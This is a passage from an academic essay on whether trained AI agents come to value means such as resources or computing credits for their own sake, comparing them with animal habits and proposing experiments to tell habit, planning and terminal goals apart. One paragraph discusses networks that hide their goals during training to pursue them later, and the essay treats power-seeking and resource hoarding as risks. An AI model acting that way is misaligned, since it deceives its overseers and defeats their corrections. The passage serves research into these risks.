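Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár formalize the problem of generalization in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the network acts optimally in every training situation. If acquiring resources always helped in training, this set could include both a reward for finishing tasks and a reward for finishing tasks while holding as many resources as possible. Behaviour in training can't show which of these the network will pursue elsewhere. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) similarly warns that motives that produce almost identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment.

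Habits are often tied to the place where an animal acquired them, as with the rats that ignored devaluation only in the box where they had been heavily trained. So if a network gathers resources in a completely unfamiliar task, a narrow habit is a poor explanation, but either planning or a general liking for resources could still explain it.

Shard theory gives a reason to expect narrower tendencies, because particular situations activate each shard. Kokotajlo also considers goals that operate only in certain circumstances, and compares them to a company that seeks profit except when there is an obvious disaster nearby. If the company always cared about disaster relief, it would also donate to victims far away. Similarly, a network might accumulate resources in coding tasks but not in other tasks.

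Ngo and colleagues argue, however, that a general goal may be simpler for a network to represent than one with restrictions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. This shows that a trained tendency can generalize widely, but it is not an example of a means that outlived its purpose, because following instructions in French is still useful.

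### Persistence after the means stops helping

Extinction requires learning from unrewarded experience. A network with fixed weights can't do this as an animal does, so a reinforced tendency can last indefinitely. This persistence is poor evidence that the network values the means, since a rat that had lost the ability to learn would also keep pressing its lever after the rewards stopped.

Continued training can supply the missing experience. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that developers can detect and penalize a goal such as curiosity by putting the model in situations where following it doesn't lead to reward. If extinction in networks resembles extinction in animals, developers would need to do this in many settings, because an extinguished response can return in a new one.

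Training on tasks where a means has become useless differs somewhat from extinction. In extinction the reward stops, but a network that collects useless resources may still finish its task and earn full reward. Suppose it writes four correct answers, one of which includes a pointless search for extra information. A method that compares each answer's reward with the group's average finds no difference between them, so it doesn't discourage the search. The developers would have to penalize wasted steps or make them cause some failures.

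*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives reasons to expect change in both directions. Training should strengthen more general motives whenever a narrow heuristic fails on a new task and the network knows what would work better. But heuristics are quick, so training may favour them when long reasoning is a disadvantage. Experiments can't yet show how often old tendencies survive, although Brown and Young's agents still favoured features of their first goal after millions of steps of training on another.

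Training may also fail to change a tendency that the network conceals. Ngo and colleagues worry about networks that understand their situation well enough to behave as their developers want during training and pursue other goals later. Carlsmith's proposal to penalize curiosity assumes that the network isn't doing this. Solomon and Wynne's dogs are a partial parallel, since they avoided the experience that would have extinguished their jumping. But a network that conceals its goals already has goals and plans to protect them, so concealment can't explain how a simple heuristic first became an end.

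### Whether the tendency is a drive

Kokotajlo's example of boredom could fit Hull's idea of a drive, if repetition put the network into a state that it learned to escape. Resources and information are more like conditioned reinforcers, because the network would be attracted to them rather than trying to escape a state. So "drive" in the fifth premise usually means little more than a persistent goal.

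Animals' drives also depend on their bodies. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) points out that quantities such as body temperature have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds, not maximize anything. In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually supplies the reward. A network has no hunger that grows when it lacks resources and no built-in point of satiety, unless its training provides one. The analogy with drives could therefore overstate how likely such a tendency is to arise and understate how far it might go.

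Networks also lack the evolved responses that probably made the Brelands' raccoon cling to its coins and the Williamses' pigeons peck a light even when pecking lost them grain. A network inherits no ways of handling food that it could misdirect at a token. Since one of the main reasons why animals pursue useless things is therefore absent, the raccoon is a poor model for a network that hoards computing credits.

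How severe any remaining tendency is depends partly on whether it is stored in the reward function or in the policy. Marklund and colleagues show that slightly confusing means with ends in a reward function can be disastrous, but a leftover habit in the policy doesn't give the agent a new reward to maximize.

### Tendencies that come from human text

Language models may also acquire these tendencies from pretraining. The pretraining text contains many examples of people saving money, seeking power and satisfying their curiosity, so a model may imitate such behaviour before it has earned any reward. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, pretraining still substantially influences how models behave after reinforcement learning, though this influence should decline as developers use more reinforcement learning.

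Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to separate the two sources. Experimenters take a copy of the model from before the training and describe the training to it. If this "told copy" behaves like the trained model, a description was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training probably added something, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks. Schulz and Scheuber also examined 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies on machines trained on text had ruled out this kind of imitation with a test.

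That includes their own earlier experiment, which does suggest that a history of reward can change a model in lasting ways. Pairs of identical small language models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This result concerns the ability to learn and doesn't show that either model had acquired a drive.

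A language model can also change its behaviour without further training. A rat often has to taste a food again to learn that it is worth less, but a model can stop collecting credits as soon as it reads that they have expired. An instruction can just as easily make it start collecting them. Experimenters can test whether a tendency is in the weights by starting a new conversation, which removes everything the model read in the old one. They also have to delete any notes the system saved for itself, or the model may read about the tendency again.

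### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Imagine a network that earned reward for writing reports and pressed a button to get computing credits, which helped it write them. Experimenters could make the reports worthless, make the credits useless, or charge the network some of its reward for each credit. Assuming the network knows about the change, the explanations lead to different predictions:

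| Explanation | Reports become worthless | Credits become useless | Credits cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps pressing the old button, but ignores a new one | Same | Keeps pressing the old button at almost any price |
| Conditioned reinforcement | Learns to press a new button for credits, then gradually stops | Same | Learns to press a new button if the price is below the credits' stored value |
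| Instrumental planning | Stops collecting credits | Stops collecting credits | Buys credits only when they bring in more reward than they cost |
| Credits as an end | Seeks credits by any available method | Same | Gives up reward for credits, though less readily as the price rises |

The new button separates habit from the other ways in which a network might persist, which the old button alone can't do. A new lever does the same for rats. Even with fixed weights, a network that wants credits as an end should use the new button once it knows what the button does. But conditioned reinforcement requires further learning, so the experimenters would have to keep training the network with its existing critic to test for it.

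We can then use the critic to predict exactly how large a penalty a credit can carry and still reinforce pressing. Suppose the critic's estimate of future reward rises by 0.5 when a credit arrives, and later rewards count in full. If the penalty is 0.2, the prediction error is 0.3, and training strengthens pressing. If the penalty is 0.6, the error is −0.1, and training weakens it. As the critic learns that credits no longer lead to reward, the largest penalty at which training still strengthens pressing should fall towards zero. If the network has no critic or other source of internal reward, credits shouldn't reinforce pressing.

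How the experimenters devalue the reports also matters. Schulz and Scheuber suggest either telling the agent that the outcome is worthless or setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it. A language model might treat an announcement as an instruction to stop, which would hide an attachment to credits. Silent retraining avoids this problem but could alter other behaviour. In either case, the experimenters should check that the network has learned what the credits do and what the reports are now worth. They should also remove every other use for credits, since an agent that plans ahead might save them for a later task.

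Another comparison could show whether a habit depends on reward. Researchers often equate habits with model-free reinforcement learning, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts attribute them to repetition. Experimenters could reward one copy of the network for collecting credits and train another to imitate the same actions equally often. If repetition is enough to form a habit, both copies should keep pressing the old button after the credits become useless. The imitating copy's persistence couldn't come from a stored value for credits, because it never had a critic.

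A language model without a critic might still have an internal signal that works like reward. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test that uses a pattern of internal activity thought to register whether things are going well or badly for the model. As the model explored a maze, experimenters would artificially raise or lower this activity after each move. They would then stop intervening and test whether the model had become better at finding gold and avoiding mould than a model that had received no such feedback. If it had, the next step would be to test whether receiving credits produces the same activity. Experimenters would also test whether credits still produce the activity, and still teach the model a new route, after they have become useless.
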